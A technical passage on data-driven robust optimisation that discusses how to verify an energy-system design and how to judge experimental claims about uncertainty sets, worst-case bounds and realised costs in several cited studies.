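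In the last row, the uncertain number may be the outdoor temperature, which affects a heat pump's efficiency. Even if the operating problem is convex for each fixed temperature, the heuristic can fail because the worst temperature may lie between the recorded ones.

### Verifying the energy design

Wedemeyer and colleagues then tested the heuristic on a system that imports only gas. Using four representative days of twelve time steps each, the heuristic produced a design with a boiler, a combined heat and power plant, a heat pump, a chiller and cold storage. To verify the design, they fixed it and searched the convex hull of the past days for the largest energy shortfall.

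This is a max-min problem. The adversary picks a day, and the operator then picks the on/off pattern and output levels that minimize the shortfall. Their algorithm handles it by limiting the operator to a short list of on/off patterns.

1. Start the list with the best pattern for the worst past day.
2. Find the day with the largest shortfall when the operator may use only the listed patterns. Duality turns this into a single maximisation, because the output levels form a linear program once the pattern is fixed. The operator has fewer options than in reality, so the result is an upper bound on the true worst shortfall.
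3. For that day, find the operator's best response among all patterns. Its shortfall is a lower bound.
4. Add the new pattern to the list and repeat until the bounds nearly meet, or until the upper bound falls below a small tolerance.

The heuristic's design failed on one day in the hull, when the system was 1.1 kW short in a time step with an electricity demand of 313.6 kW, a shortfall of about 0.4%. Designs made from six or eight representative days had no shortfall. Neither did a design made from four days with the optimiser also free to choose the storage level at the start of the day.

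Seven of the 2⁴⁸ possible on/off patterns for four machines and twelve time steps were enough to settle the question, but the verification still took almost 11 hours, nearly all of it in step 2. The 2024 paper also concluded that rigorous robust design is practical only for small systems.

Wedemeyer and colleagues stopped the outer problem when the design was within 0.5% of the lowest cost, because solving it fully took too long. This tolerance affects the design's cost but not its safety, which they checked separately with much tighter tolerances.

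The certificate guarantees φ(x) ≤ B over the convex hull of past days, but the study gives no probability that a future day will lie in that hull. AGRO, by contrast, has a coverage calibration but no certified bound. The 2024 paper includes a caution about simplifying U to save time. Its method compresses each day into a few numbers before searching, and the worst days found in the compressed space can be more or less extreme than the real ones, so a certificate for the compressed set does not certify the original.

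### Was the tested algorithm the one analysed?

A paper's theorems and experiments often concern slightly different procedures. Goerigk and Kurtz formulated an exact search but ran a faster one. Patel and colleagues' lemma applies to the average of the decisions their algorithm produces, but the algorithm returns the last one.

Small differences in the definition of U also matter. In the theory of Patel and colleagues, the score is a distance, so the calibrated quantile q is the radius of the balls. In their experiments, the score is a squared distance, so the radius has to be √q. A program that used q as the radius there would search balls of the wrong size. The mistake wouldn't show up in the coverage figures, because they come from comparing scores with q, not from the balls the optimiser searched. When different code computes coverage and worst-case costs, a reader should look for a check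 that both use the same set.

Brenner and colleagues calibrate a ball of codes, but in the power-system experiment they search only the part of the ball inside a box set by the smallest and largest code values in their data. This change is nearly harmless. If a new day's code behaves like the old ones, its chance of falling outside the range of about 6,200 past values is 1 in 3,100 for each coordinate, or about 0.3% for eight coordinates. A quick estimate like this often shows whether a discrepancy matters.

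### Was the worst case bounded or only searched for?

A paper may call the highest cost that a search found an upper bound. The quickest test is to ask whether a worse search would lower the number. If so, it is a lower bound on φ(x). Running AGRO with fewer starting points could only lower each of its worst cases for a given decision, so its "upper bound" fails this test. A dual bound or an enclosing box passes, since poorer multipliers or a larger box would raise the number.

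Research on image classifiers has had this problem. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after the worst small change to the pixels. Most researchers estimated it by searching for that change, so a weak search made a classifier look more robust than it was. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them hindered the usual search, and a stronger search defeated six of those completely and one partly. Croce and Hein (2020) then applied one fixed group of searches to more than 50 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Since then, a standard set of searches and a public leaderboard have made such results easier to compare. The leaderboard figures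 are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because a better search could lower them. Other work proves lower bounds, which are usually well below the figures found by search.

### Could non-convexity have mattered?

Patel and colleagues, Goerigk and Kurtz, and Brenner and colleagues all used costs convex in u in their experiments, so by the hull theorem these experiments couldn't show a benefit from non-convexity.

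To learn whether non-convexity helps, an experimenter can solve the same problem over U and over its convex hull, with the same data and calibration. For a linear cost the two answers must agree, so the comparison also tests the code. They could differ with a curved cost, as in Example 2, or with on/off recourse, as in the energy study.

Ideally, the experimenter would also run each solver on each set, to separate the effect of a new set from that of a new solver. For AGRO, an exact search over the learned set may be too slow, but a gradient search over the budget set is fast enough and would show how much of the saving is due to the learned set.

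### What did the comparison measure?

Each method's robust value, min φ(x), is computed over its own uncertainty set, so a method can lower its value by leaving out high-cost scenarios, whether or not those scenarios occur. Robust values are therefore comparable only at equal coverage, and even then a lower value doesn't mean that the decisions will cost less, as the results for the plain box show in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Patel and colleagues report robust values for ten test cases but no realised costs.

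Realised costs come from applying the decision to new values of u. Brenner and colleagues report the 95% quantile of these costs on 1,000 new cases. With 95% confidence, the true quantile lies between the 936th and 964th costs, ranked from lowest to highest. This range can be wide if costs differ greatly among the worst 5% of cases.

A reported gain also depends on the method used for comparison. Zhao and colleagues report that in the knapsack test their conformal methods raised realised utility by 23.2% to 97.7% over two other robust methods, which build sets from nearest neighbours or from clusters. The same decisions did no better than those based on the plain point forecast, so the large gains suggest only that conformal sets lose less utility than older robust sets.

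### What good test results are worth

A heuristic with no certificate can still be the right choice. If a decision has no failures on 1,000 fresh days, the planner can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such days, whatever the shape of U and however poor the solver. Lower average costs are also evidence in the heuristic's favor, as are worst days that look like real weather, because they let an engineer check that the plan prepares for something that could happen. A planner who gets an answer in 40 minutes instead of 8 hours can also try several sets and sizes in a day. The energy heuristic's designs passed a rigorous check in three cases out of four and missed by less than half a percent of demand in the fourth.

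This evidence extends to instances similar to the tested ones, so how the test cases were drawn matters. In each of the eight AGRO trials on the power system, Brenner and colleagues split the same 7,300 days at random into training, calibration and test sets. Any two of the test sets share about 137 days on average, so the eight results are not independent. Each test day also has near neighbours among the training days, often the day before or after. Training on earlier days and testing on later ones, as Yeh and colleagues did for electricity prices, would be a harder test and closer to what a planner building a power plant faces.
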